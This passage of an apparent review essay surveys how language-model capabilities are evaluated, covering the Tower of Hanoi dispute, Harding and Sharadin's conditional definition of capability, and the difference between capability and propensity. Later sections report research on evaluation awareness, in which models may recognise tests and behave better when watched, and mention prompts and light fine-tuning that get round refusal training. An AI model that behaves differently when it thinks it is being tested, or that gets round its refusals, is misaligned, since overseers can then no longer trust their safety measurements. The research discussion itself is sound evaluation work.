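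The models failed at 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing. For judging examples, the reported rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so 0.55 corresponds to 27.5% wrong answers.

These are high failure rates for systems that could define the concepts, but people might not have done much better. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a human comparison group. They reviewed the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts would not have made them. That judgment is convincing for a verse that doesn't rhyme, but less so for the psychological tasks, some of which involved deciding whether a Reddit post was an example of a particular bias.

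One possible excuse is that the models had too little opportunity to reason before answering. The results for two related models count against this. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples (1 = guessing) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Producing examples | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Editing | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Disagreement with its own examples (1 = guessing) | 0.13 | 0.04 |

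The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit the concept. R1 contradicted itself less than V3, but it was no better at applying concepts overall.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and to ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also tested five other uses of the rule. The model had to write a program for it, judge whether five new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

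GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from 2026, solved 84% to 89% of 400 public tasks in the ordinary way. These three models and two weaker ones passed all five additional tests on 21% to 58% of the public tasks, and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly written tasks.

A model's pass rate should drop a lot, though, when it has to pass five tests instead of one. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. Running the five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Most of the failures thus look like ordinary unreliability, with only a small part due to the variety of the tests. In two full runs, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 and 188 tasks,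 but only 146 tasks were passed in both.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have correctly stated. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. This figure is less informative than it seems, because a wrong answer must conflict with a fully correct program. A better measure would be how often a model that writes the right program gets another test wrong, and how often people would. The team checked that people could solve the new tasks in the ordinary way, but didn't measure how people did on all five tests. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort.

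### Formal and functional competence

A model that explains rhyme well but rhymes badly may seem good at language and bad at thinking. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) proposed names for these two abilities. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of a language right, such as writing "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". Functional linguistic competence means using language to get things done, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

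Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. Certain brain areas respond when people read or listen to sentences but not when they do arithmetic or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language after brain damage, may still be able to play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. They warned against inferring good thinking from good language, or bad language from bad thinking.

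This division is easy to confuse with Chomsky's because both use the word "competence". Chomsky separated what someone knows from what they do on an occasion, whereas Mahowald and colleagues separate two kinds of ability. Chomsky's distinction applies to each kind. A tired speaker can get a verb wrong despite knowing the grammar, and a tired accountant can get a sum wrong despite knowing arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues note that their use of "competence" differs from the classic one, and add that competence and performance are often hard to separate in both models and people.

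A gap between formal and functional results therefore does not show that a model has reasoning ability it fails to use, since the model may just be better at one kind of task than the other. The 2024 verdict is also out of date for formal reasoning, because models have now solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. It may still hold for understanding people, if Mowshowitz is right that GPT-6.2 Astra has trouble telling what its user wants.

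### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models in only one direction, readily doubting that a success reflects competence but accepting a failure as evidence that competence is missing. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it.

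Hu and Frank found that auxiliary task demands, such as having to answer a question about grammar in words, were especially hard for small models.

A model's performance can also be limited by how much it can compute before it answers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as its user chooses, without producing any text. In one test, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions, but "glow sticks" after more. The weights and the question stayed the same, and the extra repetitions added no information about lamps.

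The third obstacle is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small Transformer on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network developed a general method for such sums while it still held memorised answers to the training examples. These answers continued to interfere with its results on new sums until further training removed them.

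Millière and Rathkopf also accuse some critics of "mechanistic chauvinism", which means denying that a model is competent merely because it doesn't solve a problem as people do. They argue that a model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. A giant table of memorised sums would not count, because it is useless for a sum that isn't in it. The point is fair, but it doesn't show that BERT was competent, because BERT's shortcut broke down as soon as two nouns changed places.

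The phrase "ideal conditions" is vague, and the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offered a more exact account of capability in the same year. Millière and Rathkopf mainly look inside a model to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure. That is practical for a small network that adds, but outsiders can't look inside most commercial models. In the disputes about those models, researchers have had to change the task instead and see what happened.

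### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models matched or beat the average person at several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters. For example, if A B C becomes A B E, then M N O becomes M N Q, because the last letter moves forward two places.

Models have seen the ordinary alphabet often, however, so they might have been repeating familiar patterns. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people with a made-up alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If x y l k becomes x y l b, then b f z t becomes b f z j, because the last letter moves forward two places each time. Someone with a general grasp of analogy should be able to solve such problems in any alphabet. GPT-3 did noticeably worse in the new one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar decline and concluded that the models lacked a general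 ability to reason by analogy.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models' difficulty was with counting. Solving problems in a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position, a task language models did badly at the time. GPT-4 solved the problems at roughly human level when it could write and run code to do the counting, but did about as badly as the critics had found when it could not.

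In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could follow the new alphabets by asking for the letter just after or just before a given one. The models were usually right. This makes the counting excuse less plausible for puzzles in which a letter moves only one place, since a model that can name the next letter shouldn't need to count. The result doesn't weaken the excuse for longer moves, where a model also has to keep track of how far it has gone.

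Webb and his colleagues have the stronger argument. The code could find positions in a list, but GPT-4 still had to work out which change to copy. Lewis and Mitchell can fairly reply that GPT-4 could not solve the puzzles on its own. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people also have to keep track of the steps, though this may not trouble them because they can look back at the printed alphabet. This point is weaker than it seems, because the alphabet was also in the model's prompt. The experiment supports the limited conclusion that GPT-4 could find the analogy but could not reliably apply it in an unfamiliar alphabet.

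### The Tower of Hanoi

A similar dispute, over much longer tasks, began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy declined and then fell to almost zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

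Most of the argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of *n* disks, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 to the spare peg, and afterwards move them back on top. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. As one disk takes one move, this gives

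M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

so 15 disks take 32,767 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had to write out every move and were running out of space. He estimated ten tokens per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the models tested, had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which gives the following figures:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit |
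|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles. No model could have written out the solution for 13 or more disks within the token limit, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version of their paper. But the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution takes up 2% to 4% of the limit. Even including the tokens used for reasoning, the totals were mostly well below the limit.

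Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came early and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some incomplete answers, but the moves in a shortened answer should still be correct. With eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Occasional slips also didn't explain the failures. If a model were equally likely to make a mistake at every move, a first error at around move 40 would suggest an error rate of about one in 40. At that rate, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time (0.975³¹), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. The same model also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Random sampling didn't explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved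 no eight-disk puzzles when it always chose the most likely token but solved 18.2% when it sampled.

Lawsen then changed the task by asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. They used the method above, which moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back. He took their success as proof that the models' reasoning was intact. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory.

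An experiment in "The Illusion of Thinking" itself suggests a different reading. The models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt gave the solution method and they only had to carry it out. The same happened with a puzzle in which red and blue checkers change places. It seems from Lawsen's programs that the models of 2025 knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and from the errors at move 40 that they could not reliably follow the method for hundreds of moves.

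Two of Lawsen's other objections concern the remaining puzzles. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, yet the researchers had marked every model wrong for failing to do it. They dropped these cases as well, and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The other puzzle involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find, although any solution would have earned full marks.

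Better models have since replaced all the ones in this dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games would have been nearly impossible if reasoning models in general broke down on long tasks. The 2025 failures are better understood as limits of particular models under particular conditions.

### When an excuse for failure counts

These disputes suggest that a model's failure should be attributed to an obstacle, rather than to a lack of competence, only if the model succeeds when someone removes that obstacle without supplying the answer.

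The Tower of Hanoi shows why an excuse for a model's failure should be accepted only if the model succeeds once the supposed obstacle is removed. The models failed with eight disks even though they had ample space for the answer, so lack of space can't be the reason. Untested excuses remain possible. For instance, the models usually wrote only the list of moves, and may have lost track of where the disks were. An experimenter could test this by having them write down the position of every disk after each move. If they then solved the puzzle with eight disks, the excuse would be a good one, because a record of the moves so far doesn't contain the next move.

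The condition about supplying the answer matters most when researchers retrain a model. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in their new test to BERT's training data, and BERT did very well on the test. This result alone doesn't show that BERT could already draw such inferences, because it may have learned them from the new pairs. To see what it had learned, the researchers left some types of sentence out of the additional training. BERT handled some of these correctly but scored 0% on passive sentences where the inference was valid. It had apparently learned from the other passive sentences that the answer was always no.

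Miller and Chomsky's argument about memory follows the same rule. Geiping's extra repetitions are like the counting device's extra memory, and GPT-4's code is close to it if GPT-4 wrote the code itself. Lawsen's request for a program is harder to classify because it removed the need to write thousands of moves but also replaced the task with one whose answer the models may have memorised. He could have separated these two effects by changing the puzzle's rules, for example by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, so that the standard program would no longer work.

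If a model still fails after a suspected obstacle is removed, that does not prove it lacks the ability, because a second obstacle may remain. For example, a model that can neither count nor keep track of its moves would still fail with a calculator. Its defenders may then name the second obstacle, but they must also remove it and show that the model succeeds.

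## A philosophical definition of a model's capability, 2024

People who disagree about whether a model can reason or add seldom say what they mean by "can". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin proposed that, roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. People can use this definition without believing that models have intentions, because the two philosophers treat trying as a matter of what best explains a model's output.

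To test a capability, an evaluator needs queries, which are single instances of the task, and a way to tell whether the model succeeds on each. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success is the answer 57. The evaluator can put the same query to a model using many prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" A benchmark is a fixed collection of queries with a scoring rule. Harding and Sharadin don't define a capability as a high score on a benchmark, because most capabilities have no benchmark and some, such as writing beautiful poetry or designing a new pathogen, may never have a good one.

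### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin begin with a deliberately crude test. An evaluator gives the model one query under one set of background conditions and credits it with the ability if the answer is right. They use the faults of this test to work out what a better definition needs. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

One requirement is reliability. Kevin could be right about a single vase by luck. A program that ignored its input and picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would answer "57" about once in 50,000 attempts, if that number is one token. Given enough time, it would produce every answer that any language model has ever given, but it still couldn't add. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. A single instance of hate speech may be enough to worry a developer.

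A definition also has to distinguish having an ability from showing it. Kevin, for example, doesn't lose his eye for vases when the light is poor. Harding and Sharadin cite Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and want a definition under which a model's ability can stay the same when a change of prompt or sampling method alters its results.

Finally, a model should get no credit for answers that are right by coincidence. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be picking out the shabbiest ones, which happen to be the forgeries. BERT's word-overlap shortcut and GPT-4's memorised datasets are real examples. Harding and Sharadin also give a simpler one, a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. They would still agree that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had a shortcut that gave the right answer for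 every possible vase.

### The simple analysis and the conditional one

Harding and Sharadin reject the definition that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some background conditions. They think most machine-learning researchers implicitly rely on this definition. It requires reliability, and it allows for a gap between ability and performance, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. But it also counts coincidental success as ability. If an evaluator wrote the correct sum into every prompt, a model that could only copy would reliably give the right answers, and by this definition it could add.

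More recent technical definitions have the same weakness, because they set no condition on why an answer is right. According to *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over a range of queries and prompts is well above a baseline and changes little when the wording changes slightly. This is stricter than the simple analysis, because it averages over prompts instead of requiring only one that works. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of success, δ, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. But a model that follows an instruction to say 57 answers 23 + 34 correctly with a probability of nearly 1, which is above almost any δ.

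Harding and Sharadin deal with coincidence by borrowing from the philosophy of human ability. A tradition that goes back at least to G. E. Moore, in the early twentieth century, holds that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Their version for models is as follows:

*A model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across queries, if the output is best explained as directed at the task, it succeeds.*

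In the paper, "trying" is shorthand for the condition about explanation. Someone who says a woman is running because she wants to catch a bus also predicts, for instance, that she will slow down if the bus leaves. An explanation by purpose is good to the extent that such predictions come true, and an evaluator can check them without knowing what goes on inside the runner's head or the model.

### How to test for trying

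Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test with two conditions. The model's output should change when the evaluator makes a change to the input that matters for the task, and it should stay the same when the evaluator makes a change that doesn't matter. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 matters, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" doesn't. The expected results for three prompts are:

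| Prompt | Original answer | With 24 for 23 | With "plus" for + | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for 23 + 34 | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Orders the answer 57, then asks for 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Orders a random number from 50 to 60, then asks for 23 + 34 | 57 | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 | No |

The evaluator can check the rival explanations in the same way. If the model is only repeating the number it was told to say, its answer should change when the evaluator changes 57 to 61 in the order, and stay the same when the evaluator replaces "output" with "say".

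A model can try and fail. The weak model that forgets to carry gives 75 for 47 + 38. It would give 76 for 47 + 39, and 75 again if the first question were reworded, so it passes the test even though all of these answers are wrong.

An evaluator who applied the two conditions literally would make some mistakes. A perfect adder gives the same answer to 23 + 34 and 24 + 33, so the evaluator has to change the query in a way that changes the correct answer. If the model samples tokens at random, its answer may also change by chance after an irrelevant rewording, so the evaluator should repeat each question and compare how often each answer appears. A model that always multiplies would pass too, because its answer goes from 782 to 816 when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34. To exclude it, the evaluator has to predict the new answer, not just that the answer will change. Harding and Sharadin allow for this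 when they say that an evaluator must look for changes that separate the task from its rivals.

### The protocol, with an example

Harding and Sharadin build the test into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing the task, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run every query through the model and record the output.
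4. Check each output with a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, conclude that it can do the task. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 sums under one set of conditions. On 60 of them the model tries to add. On the other 40 it does something else, such as continuing the text with more exercises, as if it were writing a worksheet. These invented results come out as follows:

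| | Queries | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tries to add | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Model does something else | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All queries | 100 | 57 | 57% |

An ordinary benchmark would report 57%. The protocol discards the 40 worksheets, so its score is 57 out of 60, or 95%. If the model had happened to write the right number in a few of the worksheets, the ordinary score would have gone up, but the 95% would have stayed the same.

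When a model succeeds only where it tries, as here, the ordinary score is the product of two rates:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(success | tries) = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

A technique can change either rate. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in a prompt mostly makes a model more likely to try, because the examples show what the task is, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. The short prompt that helped large models with nested sentences probably made them more likely to try.

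Now suppose the model tries on only 5 of the 100 queries and gets all 5 right. Its score is 100%, but the evidence is much weaker. A model that could do only 55% of such sums would still get five out of five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), but would almost never get 57 out of 60. The five sums may also be unrepresentative. If the model tries only when there is nothing to carry, a perfect score is no evidence about sums that require carrying, and running the same queries again would not help. Harding and Sharadin accept that a verdict becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more outputs. When a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, they suggest looking at its internal states instead.

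The definition doesn't specify how high the success rate has to be, so whether 95% is enough depends on how the verdict will be used. A negative verdict is less secure than a positive one, because the definition covers all background conditions and an evaluator can test only some of them.

### What counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the function that its architecture and weights compute. Everything else is a background condition, including the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling method, hidden instructions, content filters and tools. They chose this boundary because researchers routinely vary these things while still talking about the same model. They regard the boundary as largely a convention, and recommend counting something as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation.

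On this view, GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are results for one model under two sets of conditions. Harding and Sharadin agree with Firestone that a fair comparison may require different conditions for different systems, and they would have evaluators look for the conditions that suit each model best.

Fine-tuning creates a new model by their definition, because it changes the weights, and they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and earlier training. But if a very small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest that the computing power required could measure how hard the ability was to bring out. GPT-6 Astra's edit to 0.016% of Qwen's weights would be an extreme case.

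The definition is harder to apply to models that use tools. The weak model with a calculator reliably answers 85 when asked for 47 + 38. Its answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the behavioural test. Because the calculator counts as a background condition, the definition seems to imply that the weights can add, even though they only copy out the question and the result. Harding and Sharadin say that a very complex scaffold makes a new model, but a calculator is simple, so this exception does not seem to apply.

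A better answer is to rig the calculator to return a wrong result. If it returns 86 for 47 + 38 and the model reports 86, copying explains the output better than adding does. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, turns interventions like this into a general method. It measures success on a task with no help, with the correct results of the earlier steps the task depends on, and with false results for those steps. It doesn't discard any outputs on the grounds that the model didn't try. For 47 + 38, an evaluator could supply the correct intermediate result, 7 + 8 = 15, or a false one, 7 + 8 = 16. A model that does well with the correct result and badly without it probably has trouble with the earlier step and not with the rest of the sum.

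Content filters raise the opposite problem. Suppose a filter catches every harmful output before the user sees it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model still has the general ability to produce such outputs but cannot exercise it where it is deployed. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, though the box with the glass in it may not be. They accept testing either the model alone or the model with its filter, as long as the evaluator states which was tested.

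The easiest part of the 2024 paper for evaluators to adopt is its idea that an evaluation should specify both the identity of the system and its background conditions, such as temperature, tools and limits on computation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts this idea, but its framework does not include a check on whether the system tried.

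### Refusals, and people who can't bring themselves to try

Many developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. As a result, the models refuse most harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training leaves most abilities intact and only makes the model less likely to try. The training changes the weights relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and well-designed prompts can get around it.

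Refusals therefore lower an ordinary score but not a conditional one. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 requests for a fraudulent email and writes 9 convincing ones in the remaining 10 cases, its ordinary score is 9% and its conditional score is 90%. The conditional score is a better estimate of what someone could get out of the model after overcoming the refusals, and the 10% rate of trying indicates how often the model complies without special effort.

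The account has a problem if refusal training works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to try. The protocol then has no outputs to score. Yet it might still be true that the model would write a convincing email if it tried, and if so, it has the ability under the definition. Harding and Sharadin admit that most people would prefer to say that the training had removed the ability.

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the same objection to conditional analyses of human ability in the 1960s. A man with a severe phobia of spiders might easily pick one up if he tried, but be unable to bring himself to try. The analysis wrongly implies that he can do it. It can also wrongly imply that someone lacks an ability. A woman may be able to dance, but get so nervous when she tries that she only flails about. A golfer who misses a short putt is less of a problem, since Harding and Sharadin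 only require reliable success.

Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed a repair in 2017. On their analysis, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and trying to do that action would normally result in her doing the thing. The nervous dancer might succeed by trying to follow the music. The man with the phobia has no such action available, so he can't pick up the spider. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that this version is still open to Chisholm and Lehrer's objection and has two further problems.

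Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt the repair if necessary, and measure how available an action is to a language model by the total probability of the texts that would count as performing it. This measure would classify the perfect refuser correctly. But refusal training works by lowering those probabilities, so a model would count as less able as its refusal training improved. That conflicts with one reason they introduced the conditional, which was to keep a model's abilities separate from its inclinations.

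Voudouris and colleagues suggest a way to gather evidence about whether a model can do a dangerous task that it never attempts. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it by measuring how it behaves under safe loads. An evaluator could likewise test the model on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one and extrapolate. They say the difficulty is establishing which features the harmless and dangerous tasks must share.

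### Whether behaviour can identify trying

Harding and Sharadin name several limits of their behavioural test. It can't separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions, such as understanding a language and being extremely sensitive to which words occur together. For some tasks, such as translation, an evaluator may not find any irrelevant change to make to the input. It can also be hard to know how much rewording is enough to be sure that a model isn't relying on a memorised text.

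A more serious problem is that the definition and the test can give different results when errors are systematic. Suppose the three wrong answers in the table of 100 sums all came from forgetting to carry. The behavioural test counts them as attempts at addition, just as it counts the answer 75 to 47 + 38. But under the definition, the task a model is doing depends on the best explanation of its output, and "adding each column without carrying" predicts these answers perfectly, while "adding" does not. An evaluator who classed them as a different task for this reason would discard them, and the score would rise from 57 out of 60 to 57 out of 57. A model that never carried could even get a perfect score for addition, because all its wrong answers would be discarded.

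Fixing the test in advance, as the protocol requires, prevents an evaluator from reclassifying failures after seeing the results. It doesn't settle whether adding without carrying is a bad attempt at addition or a successful attempt at something else. Teachers have more evidence with a child, who may cross out 75 when someone points to the missing 1. An evaluator could ask the model to check its work, without saying what was wrong, and see whether it changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. If it does, that would be some evidence that it was trying to find the sum.

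Harding and Sharadin think the question may ultimately depend on what the model computes internally. But *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that research on models' internal workings has to start from a careful analysis of their behaviour, as neuroscience does with the brain. This seems right for trying. To find the internal states that go with trying to add, researchers first need examples in which they are confident the model is trying, and so far they can only get these from its behaviour.

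### A curve instead of a verdict

The protocol gives a yes-or-no answer, but Voudouris and colleagues think that capabilities come in degrees, like fragility. They think evaluators should measure how success changes as a task gets harder. To illustrate the weakness of a single score, they imagine someone with no theory of heat testing a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five of them respond, so the tester records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. This figure rises with the real temperature, but it also depends on which indicators the tester happened to have.

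They define a capability by a function *p*(*v* | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of digits, steps and carries, which the evaluator has to specify before testing. In the invented example, the 60 attempted sums might consist of 30 without a carry, all correct, and 30 with a carry, 27 of them correct. The 95% is then an average of 100% and 90%, and a test with only carry sums would have given 90%. The two rates are more useful than the average for predicting how the model will do on a different set of sums.

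Voudouris and colleagues distinguish features that make a task harder from features that give a system more or less incentive to do it. They define a capability as how the system's behaviour varies with the difficulty, and a propensity as how it varies with the incentives. They have no separate test for whether the system is trying. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that more capability consistently improves results, while too much or too little of a propensity can be harmful.

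*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes another option from psychological testing, in which each question requires certain skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Someone with all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip, and anyone else does so with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. Here *s* represents the gap between ability and performance, and *g* represents coincidence. But a model that can add and gets 57 out of 100 sums right would have a slip rate of 43%. That figure combines 3 addition mistakes with 40 responses that were worksheets, which Harding and Sharadin's protocol keeps separate.

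Separating difficulty from incentive could also help distinguish what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, but only if the evaluator can vary one without the other. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, every additional disk made the puzzle harder and the answer longer, and at least one model stopped early to keep its answer short. A curve of success against the number of disks would therefore reflect both capability and inclination. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory of which features matter for AI systems. Until there is one, an evaluator who finds a falling curve still has to check each output to see whether the model was attempting the task.

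## Best and usual behaviour in tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

Psychologists measure a person's maximum performance by setting up conditions in which most people try, and they trust those conditions instead of checking each answer for effort. AI evaluators have adopted the distinction between best and usual behaviour, mostly under other names. They use "capability" for what a model can do and "propensity" for what it tends to do when several behaviours are open to it.

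Capability and propensity don't exactly match maximum and typical performance. If a company's programmers use a model for a month, the average quality of the code it writes is typical performance but not a propensity. Propensities include caution, flattery and risk-taking, which are closer to what Cronbach's personality questionnaires measure. An evaluator can therefore report a model's capabilities and propensities without having measured how well it does everyday work.

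Few papers on language models use the psychologists' terms. *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) uses "maximum performance" for a model's best score over several prompts on Italian-language tasks, which has nothing to do with effort. Sackett's three conditions for maximum performance are still a useful checklist: people have to know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for only a short time. Each has a rough counterpart in tests of language models.

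### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and the term does not imply that the model is conscious. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for it in the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one model to describe the activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Claude's responses and counted a response as aware if any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

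The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and the choice of 50 points is arbitrary, so the percentages mean little by themselves. Comparisons between them are more trustworthy. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar signal in the activations of six open models, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it. Such a signal may partly reflect exam-style formatting. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately, one Google model's score at spotting tests fell from 0.676 to 0.508, where guessing would score 0.5.

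Klehe and Anderson's students worked harder when they were watched, but the effect on models seems to be different. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), test-like wording can produce longer explanations, more cautious language and stricter formatting without necessarily improving the work. Test recognition is a greater worry in tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The evidence conflicts. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports research by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which models' remarks about being tested were associated with inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour, and another in which recognising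 a test and acting on it varied independently.

Evaluators already take the problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) states that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and similar behaviour. Awareness does no harm in a test of capability as long as the model tries, but it undermines a test of propensity, which depends on the model behaving as it would outside a test. A single run therefore can't serve both purposes well.

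### Asking a model to try hard

The simplest equivalent of telling people to do their best is to put the same instruction in the prompt. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models four writing tasks, with and without a message stressing the importance of doing well. Judges compared the results in pairs. The message improved the output in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and versions written with it won 76.8% of comparisons. They won 84.0% for essays but only 61.8% for translations, perhaps because an essay gives a model more room to show effort. Judges may also prefer essays that merely sound more earnest.

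Other wordings have less dependable effects. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) put short messages, including a promise of $1,000 for success, before a variety of tasks. Messages that called the work meaningless or futile lowered effort and performance, but encouraging messages had mixed effects. In tests of manipulation, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models hardly changed their behaviour when a prompt merely restated an existing goal as a performance measure.

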